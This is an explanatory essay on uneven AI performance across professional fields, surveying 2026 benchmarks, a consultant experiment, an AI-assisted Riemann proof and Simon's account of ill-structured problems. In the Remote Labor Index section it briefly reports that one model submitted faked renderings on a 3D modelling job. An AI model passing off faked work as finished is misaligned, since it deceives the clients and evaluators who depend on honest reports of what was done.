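# Why AI capability varies across professional domains and what that means for deployment risk

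## What uneven AI capability means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do some professional work as well as the best human experts, and do other work badly. Researchers use the term *jaggedness* for this unevenness, in which a system does one task at expert level and fails at another that people find no harder. Jaggedness matters to anyone deciding where to use AI, because a strong result in one profession is poor evidence of how well AI will do in another. Explanations mostly focus on the professions themselves: how well defined their problems are, whether practitioners get feedback they can learn from, whether anyone can check results automatically, and whether practitioners face an opponent.

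Two results from November 2026 illustrate the spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the hypothesis were true. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the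 Riemann hypothesis and not some other statement, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests AI on office work. Professionals in 13 domains wrote 70 realistic requests, each about a particular spreadsheet file, along with yes-or-no criteria that a good answer has to meet. The best of 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met every criterion on 38.3% of its attempts, and the median configuration did so on 19.3%. The scoring is strict because an answer must meet all of a request's criteria, and there are 791 criteria in total, about 11 per request. A system that met any given criterion 92% of the time would still pass only about 39% of requests if its misses fell at random. Gemini's answers could therefore be almost right most of the time, but an almost-right answer may be useless in a workbook that feeds a budget.

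The two results cannot be compared directly, because some of the gap comes from differences in human help. Alpöge steered Claude for months, and Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. The spreadsheet systems had no expert helping them. Even so, AI is strong in mathematics, and the Riemann proof is not an isolated success. Williams recounts that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most prestigious in mathematics, in September and released 706 significant results at once a month later. Williams also raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for such problems does not carry far beyond mathematics and coding, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

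### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text from the internet until it can predict what comes next well enough to answer questions, write reports or produce computer code. Metz (2026) explains in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* that companies also improve the model through reinforcement learning, in which it works through thousands of problems and the training strengthens the methods that led to right answers.

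The systems in the spreadsheet test were AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools. An agent can open a file, run a calculation, read the output and use it to choose the next step, repeating this many times before it delivers a result.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks resemble exams, with multiple-choice questions and an answer key. Others are closer to real work, which makes scoring harder and less certain. For the spreadsheet requests, Garre and colleagues had a second AI agent open each file and score it using the professionals' criteria, so the scores depend on that agent's marking as well as on the work itself.

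### Four distinctions

One common mistake in claims about what AI "can do" in a profession is to generalize from a task to a whole domain. A domain, or field, is a profession or branch of work, such as law or accounting, and it consists of many different tasks. Metz gives the example of the pocket calculator, which did arithmetic much faster than any person but could not replace an accountant. Benchmark designers address this problem by sampling tasks from across an occupation. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work, has at least 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, all based on work an expert produced.

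An average score can hide large differences between occupations. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) tested 15 models on 480 questions based on the published guidance of regulators, licensing boards and professional associations for 116 occupations. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, answered 60.3% correctly overall, but it got every question right for financial managers and none right for actuaries, two jobs most people would consider similar. These extremes are weak evidence because each occupation had only about four questions, and knowing a profession's rules is a small part of practising it.

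A system may also be able to reach a result without reaching it consistently. Suppose it has a 38% chance of getting a given request fully right, and that its attempts are independent. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once about 91% of the time, and all five times less than 1% of the time. Which figure matters in practice depends on whether anyone can identify a correct attempt. In formal mathematics, a program does this. One success was enough for the Riemann proof, however many attempts failed, because the checkers would have rejected the failures. Spreadsheet work is harder to check. The files hold about 31,000 filled cells per request on average, and a person who wants to know whether an agent's answer left something out may have to redo much of the work.

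Producing a convincing document is also different from achieving the result it was meant for. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, specialists in each field score *GDPval* by ranking two unlabelled pieces of work on the same task, one by the model and one by a human professional. This is a sensible way to compare documents, but nobody puts the work to use, so the rankings can't show whether a sales plan would have sold anything or whether a contract would have held up in a dispute. This limitation is especially serious for AI because, as MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* warns, some AI-generated answers look credible even when they are wrong.

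The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an example of the reverse. In *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) reports that the proof is 60,000 pages long and almost unreadable. Alpöge had first given a figure of 250,000 pages, which he later called a joke. The proof persuades no one as a document, but it settles whether the hypothesis is true, which is the main purpose of a proof. Mathematicians also want proofs to teach them something, and this one has not done so yet.

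Capability is what a system can do in a test, but deployment also depends on the access, staff and rules of the organisation using it. In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick gives an example. A research team used GPT-4.1, now an old model, to redo an entire issue of Cochrane reviews, which pool many medical studies to establish what the evidence supports. The system did roughly 12 work-years of reviewing in two days and was more accurate than the human reviewers. However, it could not open supplementary files or email researchers to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they still meant that the process needed a human expert. Other obstacles have nothing to do with ability. AI may find promising drugs much faster than older methods do, but clinical trials still need patients, who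 take time to recruit and monitor.

People may also deploy a system for work it does badly, and they may not notice unless something warns them. This finding made jaggedness a subject of research.

### The consultant experiment

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. The journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026. The frontier is an imagined line around everything that AI does well. If AI's abilities matched human ideas of difficulty, the line would be smooth, with easy tasks inside and hard ones outside. The researchers called it jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to people can lie on opposite sides.

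Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes how the researchers first measured each consultant's baseline skill. They then randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short introduction to writing good prompts (the instructions a user types in). The two kinds of assignment were both close to the consultants' normal work. One was to develop a new product and bring it to market, which involved generating ideas, analysis and persuasive writing. The other was a brand strategy case that the researchers chose to be beyond GPT-4's ability. To solve it, a consultant had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

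On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher in quality. Consultants who scored in the bottom half of the baseline assessment improved by 31%, compared with 11% for those in the top half.

The brand strategy case went the other way:

| Group | Correct answers on the brand strategy case |
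|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting | 60% |

The two groups with AI averaged about 65% correct, 19 percentage points below the group without it, which is the drop that MIT Sloan and others quote. About 15% of the consultants without AI got the case wrong, compared with 29% of those with GPT-4. Those who also had the short introduction to using the tool did worse, with 40% getting the case wrong. Harvard Business School attributes the failure to over-reliance. GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants who could have solved the case themselves trusted its analysis and reached the wrong conclusion.

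The experiment is a limited guide to current AI. The researchers picked the second assignment because they expected GPT-4 to fail at it, so the 19-point drop shows what can happen when people use AI beyond its limits, but not how much ordinary consulting work is beyond them. The size of the drop is also specific to one model from 2023, and today's models are far stronger. Mollick, one of the experimenters, remarks in One Useful Thing that very hard mathematics was famously outside the frontier until recently. The observation about people is less dated. Experienced professionals doing familiar work had no obvious signal that they had gone beyond the AI's limits.

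Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, gave the idea a second name in 2024, "jagged intelligence". He argued that many human abilities are closely correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. This is why professional qualifications are useful, because someone who has passed a hard accounting exam can almost certainly also copy a number correctly. The same inference is unsafe for AI. Metz describes a software engineer, Anuradha Weeraman, who told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk, a few months after AI systems had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

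Commentators disagree about whether jaggedness will last. Karpathy's own examples quickly became outdated, and the economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing". The writer Tomas Pueyo goes further, arguing that AI will end up better than people even at the things it is relatively bad at, because human ability is more or less fixed while AI's is growing fast. Mollick doubts this in One Useful Thing, partly because language models do not permanently remember what they learn on the job, and a lasting gap of that sort could keep many human tasks out of AI's reach. Another economist, Joshua Gans, told Metz that there are gaps and people do not always know where they are, which holds whoever is right about the long run. Fewer gaps would mean fewer errors, but users could also grow less watchful and miss more of the errors that remain.

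A gap in AI ability causes harm when people act on an error that nobody caught in time. When an AI system writes a faulty proof in Lean, the checker rejects it and only some computing time is wasted. If the consultants' brand strategy case had been real, the wrong recommendation could have gone to the client. The central question is therefore whether the fields where AI is weakest are also those where undetected errors do the most harm. If they are, low benchmark scores are a fair guide to where to be careful. If not, the worst damage could come from a field in which AI scores well and people have stopped checking.

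## How much AI performance differs between fields

To judge whether AI is weakest where its errors do the most harm, we need to know which fields it is weakest in. Several benchmarks from 2026 score the same models in many fields. Most show large differences between fields, but the lowest-scoring fields vary from one benchmark to another, and the size of the gap depends considerably on how each benchmark awards points.

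### Scores by field

Professional knowledge is the easiest thing to compare across fields, because an exam question can have one right answer in any occupation. For ORQA, released in September 2026, Krishnan and colleagues tested models without web access on questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. The leading models answered 78–80% of the questions correctly for healthcare practitioners, 44–46% for installation, maintenance and repair, and 36–43% for office and administrative support. With only 52 questions for healthcare practitioners and 23 for office support, the margins of error are roughly ±11 and ±20 percentage points, even if the questions are independent of one another. The gap between those two groups is probably real, but the order of the groups between them could easily be due to chance.

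Many wrong answers were failures of recall. One question for flight attendants was about boarding pay under a single airline's collective agreement, which models rarely knew but could look up with a search tool. With web search, the leading models' overall score rose from around 60% to 78–80%. Some of the difference between occupations may come from how often their rules appear in training text, and that difference might be smaller for systems that can look things up.

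Business-school cases are closer to actual work, because a good answer is an argued analysis. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BusinessCaseBench, a July 2026 benchmark of 615 questions from 238 cases in 18 disciplines. One question is whether a hospital should promote a division chief who is an excellent clinician but clashes with its collaborative culture. The researchers turned each instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model marked the answers against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.4% when each answer earned partial credit for the share of checklist items it satisfied, but only 49.6% of its answers satisfied every item.

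*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark of 1,490 tasks in 13 domains, drawn from projects that professionals had already completed, often over days or weeks. An agent works on a virtual computer with the profession's own software, and scripts check its work wherever a fixed check is possible. On the 152 public tasks, the best combination of model and agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in the company's Codex agent, earned full marks 24% of the time. Its rate was 38% on the easiest of three tiers and zero on the hardest.

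*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, October 2026) compared just two fields, healthcare and finance. Professionals wrote 130 tasks that would take a person an average of about 14 hours in healthcare and 17 in finance. An attempt passes only if it meets all of a task's criteria, of which there are typically around 50.

| Source | Scoring | Weakest field | Strongest field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan and colleagues | Multiple choice, leading models | Office and administrative support, 36–43% | Healthcare practitioners, 78–80% |
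| Patel and colleagues | Partial credit, average of three models | Marketing and sales, 80.1% | Business and government relations, 95.0% |
| Patel and colleagues | Complete answers only, average of three models | Operations and service management, 25.8% | Decision analysis, 82.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Partial credit, two leading models | Education, below 25% | Computational mathematics, and agriculture and environment, about 55–85% |
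| Finley and colleagues | All criteria met, best model | Finance, 23.9% | Healthcare, 24.7% |

The two rows for BusinessCaseBench are based on the same answers, scored in different ways. The gap between the weakest and strongest disciplines is 15 points with partial credit and 57 points when only complete answers count. The discipline that comes last also depends on the scoring method.

Healthcare is far ahead in ORQA but level with finance in DAYJOB. On the longer tasks, agents made errors that an exam on professional rules would not reveal, such as accepting premises that the records contradicted or carrying a wrong input through an otherwise consistent analysis. Pass rates also depend on the number of criteria per task. A system that meets any one criterion 97% of the time, with its misses falling at random, would pass 72% of tasks with 11 criteria and 22% of tasks with 50. A field whose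 professionals write longer checklists will therefore look harder for AI even if the AI's work is equally good.

Published scores in law range from zero to about three-quarters. Sun and colleagues found averages of 50–55% in business and law. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to build tests and training data for AI, put Claude Opus 5.5 at 73.5% on multi-hour tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting combined. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested Opus 5.5 and other models for *GDPx*, a November benchmark of 11 high-value domains from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and report that nearly every model scored exactly zero on the legal and finance tasks. They were looking for tasks that current systems can rarely solve, and the best model scored 12% overall. When every model scores zero, the test can't show how close each one came to succeeding.

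Some low scores in GDPx mostly reflect safety classifiers rather than ability. These filters, which companies put on their models to block risky requests, sometimes stopped Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. Kan and colleagues therefore published a second ranking without those three domains. The first ranking still matters to a security team choosing a model, because a model can't help with tasks it is blocked from attempting.

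### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 paid projects on the freelance marketplace Upwork. The projects span 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modelling, video and data analysis, and half took a freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge the AI's deliverable by comparing it with the freelancer's.

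When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 reports scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score grew about sixteenfold in 13 months, far more than most of the differences between fields in the table.

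Better models are only part of the reason. In the July round, a second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. An organisation that runs the same model once, without a second agent reviewing the work, should expect worse results.

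The July round also tested whether AI judges could replace the human evaluators, and they could not. The AI judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. On one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked renderings, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the model file and inspecting the geometry. BusinessCaseBench and DAYJOB also use AI judges, so their results call for some caution. Marking a written answer against a checklist is easier than inspecting a building design, and Patel and colleagues checked their marking against human annotators. But if AI judges overrate work most when it is hardest to inspect, automatic scoring will overstate AI performance in its weaker fields.

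### Consistent answers and visual perception

Most of these scores are averages over attempts and do not measure consistency. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested consistency in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 prompts that most people find easy. One prompt has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran 18 models on them repeatedly.

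The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and related variants. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Weaker models fell much further. Among 12 representative models, all could solve at least 98.5% of the families of related prompts some of the time, but the least consistent was reliable on only 18.6%.

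Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a system that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The same arithmetic can turn a small difference between fields into a large one. Suppose AI gets 98% of steps right in one profession and 96% in another, and a job needs 20 correct steps. If errors are independent, AI will complete 67% of jobs without a mistake in the first profession and 44% in the second. So two fields with nearly equal benchmark scores may need quite different amounts of checking.

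Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions from November, shows a similar weakness. No model scored above 27.5% on counting. Neither result gives the error rate on ordinary images. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four runs, and *HumanSightBench* selected questions that were easy for people and hard for models.

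Poor vision should hurt AI more in fields that depend on drawings, scans or site photographs than in fields that work mainly with text. Agents' Last Exam offers a hint of this. About a third of its public tasks have graphical software as their main tool, but agents mostly avoided it and wrote scripts instead. However, when Sun and colleagues sorted one agent's failures by cause, about three-quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. They see missing domain knowledge as the bigger obstacle, and suggest that agents fall back on scripts because they don't know how a specialist would work.

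### What the comparisons can bear

A benchmark score depends on how hard the tasks are, and nobody has a way to make tasks equally hard in law and in nursing. The time a task takes people may not be a reliable common measure of difficulty. In programming, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this did not hold in the Remote Labor Index.

Benchmark authors also choose tasks with AI in mind. Krishnan and colleagues removed any question that three smaller models all answered correctly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that authors favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI systems when the interesting comparison is with people. This kind of selection can hide differences between fields as well as create them. If benchmark authors in every field keep making tasks harder until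 the best model fails most of them, all fields will end up with similar low scores, even if AI is much better at the everyday work of some fields than others.

AI performance also varies widely within fields. In BusinessCaseBench, the discipline a question belonged to explained only 3.6% of the variation in question scores. The particular case it came from explained about 22%, and nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case. A manager who knows that AI does well in finance on average therefore still knows little about how it will do on a particular valuation. On finance questions, models averaged 85.9% when the company was real and 70.9% when it was invented. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included the real companies' finances. If so, AI will do worse on a private firm's unpublished accounts than the finance average suggests.

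#### Human baselines

A benchmark score of 40% may be above or below what a professional would get. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study for Mercor, Barton (2026) paid 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from the company's accounting benchmark. The accountants, who averaged five and a half years' experience, scored about 37%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under 10 minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours.

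This doesn't mean accountants are bad at accounting. The people who wrote the tasks wanted to trip up AI systems, so they hid requirements in the files and made them build on one another. Overlooking a single number could ruin the result. The accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company beforehand. The task writers had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. Barton notes that the tasks tested searching through files and following instructions closely, which AI does well, and left out dealing with clients.

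GDPval, the benchmark of documents from 44 occupations, compares models with a much more demanding standard, the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that graders rated the best 2025 model as good as or better than these professionals on just under half of the tasks. A model at 40% would have lost most of its comparisons in GDPval but beaten the average accountant in the Mercor study. The review gives more weight to the trend in GDPval scores, which roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models, than to the scores themselves, partly because the graders' agreement with one another was limited.

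ORQA and BusinessCaseBench compare models with published guidance and with instructors' solutions, so they don't show how well a working professional would do. Office support has the lowest score in ORQA, which may be because AI is bad at it or because the questions are so obscure that most office workers would get them wrong too.

#### New generations of models

Field scores go out of date quickly. On the four accounting tasks, OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, GPT-5 later reached about 69%, and several current models are at or near 100%. Over the roughly two years between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, BusinessCaseBench scores rose most in economics (31.7 points), accounting (28.8) and finance (28.7). Fields where a computer can check the result may improve fastest, so the ranking of fields can change as well as the scores.

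Several rows in the table already describe models that newer ones have replaced. ORQA and BusinessCaseBench mainly tested GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 models, and Agents' Last Exam tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Kan and colleagues complain that AI companies still report new models' scores on an old test, GDPval, whose tasks date from before agents were common and, in their view, no longer suit what the systems can do.

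#### Unmeasured work

Most occupations have little benchmark data to compare. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, matches 29 benchmarks to the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. It counts a task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts correspond to it. By that standard, 924 tasks (about 5%) are covered, and 208 occupations have at least one covered task.

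| Job family | Occupations with a covered task |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administrative | 21 of 51 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

The benchmarks cover no occupations in six of the 22 job families. Coverage also varies within a profession. For example, the benchmarks include a lot of lawyers' work but hardly anything that legal secretaries or court clerks do. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

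That estimate is probably too high. The map leaves out benchmarks that current models have mastered and question-and-answer exams such as ORQA, and Mercor acknowledges that any incomplete list makes coverage look smaller than it is. Mercor also builds benchmarks commercially, so it has an interest in finding gaps. But Sun and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They divided digital work into 55 subfields and found that GDPval covers 16 and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Together, 16 major earlier benchmarks missed 13 subfields.

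These comparisons mostly leave out physical work, which matters more in some professions than in others. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to current robots, but nursing is not, because robots can do little of it even in tightly controlled surroundings. AI systems get their best ORQA scores on healthcare practitioners' work, but a system that knows a lot about patient care may still be unable to do physical tasks such as turning a patient over in bed.

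### One general ability?

There is a case for paying less attention to fields. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer a general factor of intelligence from those correlations. If AI models have something similar, a buyer could pick the model with the best overall score and expect it to be the best choice nearly everywhere. It helps to split a model's score in a field into three parts:

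score = the model's general strength + how easy the field is for AI + how well this model suits this field

If one general ability drives performance, models should rank in much the same order in every field, and their scores across fields should rise together.

Some evidence fits this. Krishnan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the ranking of models in ORQA and their ranking in GDPval, where 1 would mean an identical order, even though ORQA is an exam and GDPval is a comparison of documents. Only five models appear in both, so 0.90 means that two neighbouring models swapped places. The correlation was 0.92 across the 11 models that ORQA shares with a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Progress has also been broad. Between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4, the average partial-credit score in BusinessCaseBench rose from 63.9% to 87.2%, and all 12 disciplines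 with at least 15 questions gained more than 10 points.

But both ranking comparisons are weak evidence for a single ability, because they mix leading models with much weaker ones, which almost any sensible test would separate. The joint rise over time is also weak evidence, because developers could have improved their models separately in each field over the same two years. A better test would be a factor analysis, which uses many models' scores in many fields to estimate how much of the variation one common factor explains.

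Among the strongest models, which one performs best seems to depend on the field. In GDPx, Claude Opus 5.5 won in chip design, hardware design and quantitative trading, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon won in biology and narrowly in software engineering, and GPT-6 Astra won in materials science. Safety classifiers probably explain the biology result, but Kan and colleagues did not find that they affected the other five. Claude Fable 5's results are also hard to explain by a single ability. It scored almost twice as high as the next model in the July round of the Remote Labor Index, but its 88.0% on business cases was no better than the 88.4% of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues suggest that training a model for software engineering does not necessarily improve this sort of analysis.

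A high general score doesn't guarantee adequate work either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index and also tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, Hong and colleagues found that the leading models averaged 65% on those tasks. The following month, Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

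The evidence supports a general ability that separates strong models from weak ones, though even the best models still perform differently across fields. Even a perfect general factor would not explain why some fields are harder for AI than others. Models from competing companies have closely matching results. In BusinessCaseBench, the order of difficulty of the disciplines was nearly the same for the three models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In ORQA, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got largely the same questions right and wrong, with a correlation of 0.94. One company's training choices can't explain this similarity, so the cause must lie in the tests, in training methods and data that all the companies share, or in the fields' own problems.

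## Ill-structured problems

Models from rival companies perform poorly in much the same fields, so part of the explanation may be the work itself. Some professional problems are far better defined than others. A tax return has a form and a rule for nearly every line, whereas directors who want a new company strategy may not agree on what the strategy is for. Researchers call a problem *ill structured* when its goal, options or test of success are not fully specified at the start.

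In the classic analysis, *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, argued that such problems were not out of reach for the AI methods of the time. He thought "ill structured" had become a leftover category like "UFO", which covers whatever nobody has explained yet. To give the term a clearer meaning, he started by describing well-structured problems.

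### Six conditions

For Simon, a problem is well structured to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. There is a definite test of whether a proposed solution is right, and a machine could apply it.
2. The solver can describe the starting point, the goal and every situation it might reach or consider on the way.
3. The solver can describe the possible moves, including moves that it may want to think about even though the rules forbid them.
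4. The solver has terms in which to express anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If solving the problem means acting on the world, the solver's model predicts the effects of each action with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes a practicable amount of computing and searching.

On Simon's analysis, finding a proof in formal logic is an ill-structured problem, even though it seems ideally well-structured, with a proof checker such as Lean to supply the test and no outside world to model. Someone looking for a proof may work backwards from the conclusion, borrow the shape of a different proof, or reason about the logical system from outside it, and nobody can list all these resources in advance. Many theorems take too much searching to prove if the solver sticks to the terms it started with, which is why the theorem provers of 1973 usually failed on difficult ones. Simon remarks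 that ingenuity, whatever it is, generally means going beyond those terms. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), which sorts AI tasks by how structured they are, still classes theorem proving as well-structured, which by Simon's account fits checking a proof but not discovering one.

Chess meets fewer of the conditions for a well-structured problem. Every position has a best move in principle, but finding it can take more computing than anyone has. A program therefore picks the move with the highest approximate score, which may still lose the game. Players also can't take back a move on the real board, and the opponent may reply in a way the program didn't predict, giving it a new problem to solve.

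Designing a house meets none of these criteria, at least if the architect is trying to be original. There is no agreed test of a good house, and nobody could list all the forms and materials an architect might consider (Simon mentions ice and camel hides). Drawings and models predict only some of what the building will be like. Frank Lloyd Wright presumably did not intend his roofs to leak, but they often did. Relevant information also turns up late in the process, sometimes by accident.

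### Structure depends on the solver

Simon's first main claim is that there is no boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems. How well structured a problem is depends on the solver, because a search that is practical for one solver may be hopeless for another. Chess programs played modestly in 1973. Modern programs search far more of the game, so chess is better structured for them, although its rules are the same.

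Knowledge matters as well as computing power. If a solver can attend to only a little information at a time but has an enormous memory, the problem keeps changing as it remembers things. Simon suggests that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in the size of this store of relevant knowledge.

Simon even says that there are hardly any well-structured problems in the world, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a solver. Benchmark writers do this formalising. In the business-school question about whether to promote a hospital's division chief, the case writer has already gathered the facts and framed the decision, which a real hospital manager would have to do first. He accepts that much of the effort in problem solving goes into this preparation. If so, an AI system can score well on a benchmark without doing a large part of the job.

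### Well structured in the small

The second claim explains how people solve ill-structured problems. In Simon's example, an architect starts with little more than the size of the family and a budget. The architect divides the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and wiring. When the architect gets to the heating, they remember or look up what a heating system has to do, such as keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside. Designing the heating is now a fairly well-structured problem, though nobody had specified it at the start. Simon describes the design as well structured "in the small", though it is ill structured "in the large".

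Organisations work in a similar way. Simon quotes a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray, a senior British Admiralty official, of how the navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord and his assistant chief set out the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. The Director of Naval Construction then sketched alternative ships, with estimates of size and cost, and the Sea Lords chose between them. Next, the Engineer-in-Chief placed the engines and propellers, and the Director of Naval Ordnance placed the guns and magazines. Specialists in torpedoes, wireless, navigation and other fields joined in turn, until about 14 departments had taken part.

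Each department had a reasonably clear task, but the process as a whole met none of the six conditions. Murray considered the last stage the most difficult. By then the departments' requirements overlapped and the ship could not satisfy all of them, so the specialists held round-table conferences to agree on the least damaging compromises.

### What goes wrong between the parts

Simon recognised that when people split a problem up and concentrate on one part, they tend to neglect its connections with the others. They may undo an earlier decision because they have forgotten the reasons for it. A finished design can therefore pass every test that anyone thinks of at the end and still break a requirement that it met halfway through, and other requirements never occur to anyone.

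Suppose a design has 20 parts, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. All of them will be right about 67% of the time, the same as for 20 steps in a row. But 20 parts also form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and two parts can conflict even when each is right on its own, as when a boiler of the correct size does not fit a cupboard of the correct size.

| Chance that any given pair conflicts | Chance that the whole design is right |
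|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 55% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% |

Errors in real projects are rarely independent, because one misreading of the client's wishes can spoil many parts at once. This clustering makes a flawless design more likely than these figures imply, but it also makes the failures worse.

Simon describes two ways to reduce the danger. The first is to divide the work into parts that are as self-contained as possible. If the 20 parts fall into four groups of five, and conflicts arise only within groups, only 40 pairs can conflict. With a 1-in-100 chance of conflict per pair, the design is right about 45% of the time instead of 10%. The second is to settle some general decisions early, such as the style of the house, and make every part conform to them. The order of work also affects the result. An architect who designs the facade before the floor plan will end up with a different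 house from one who starts with the floor plan.

Experienced designers consider only a small fraction of the possible connections between parts of a design. The cognitive scientist Vinod Goel analysed recordings of people who thought aloud while they worked (*Comparison of Well-Structured & Ill-Structured Task Environments and Problem Spaces*, 1992). An architect designing an automated post office divided it into 34 parts. There were 1,122 possible links between them, counting each direction separately, and the architect attended to about 7%. Goel points out that designers can choose which links to ignore, because few follow logically from the problem. This freedom keeps a large design manageable, but a designer may misjudge which links matter, and the mistake may go unnoticed until someone uses the building.

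### Four professional tasks

The six conditions can also help to compare professional work. This table is a rough scoring of four typical tasks, with "partly" worth half a point:

| Condition | Tax return | Contract | Diagnosis | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite test of success | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Describable situations | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Describable moves | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
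| Terms for all relevant knowledge | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Accurate model of the world | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Practicable effort | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Total out of 6 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |

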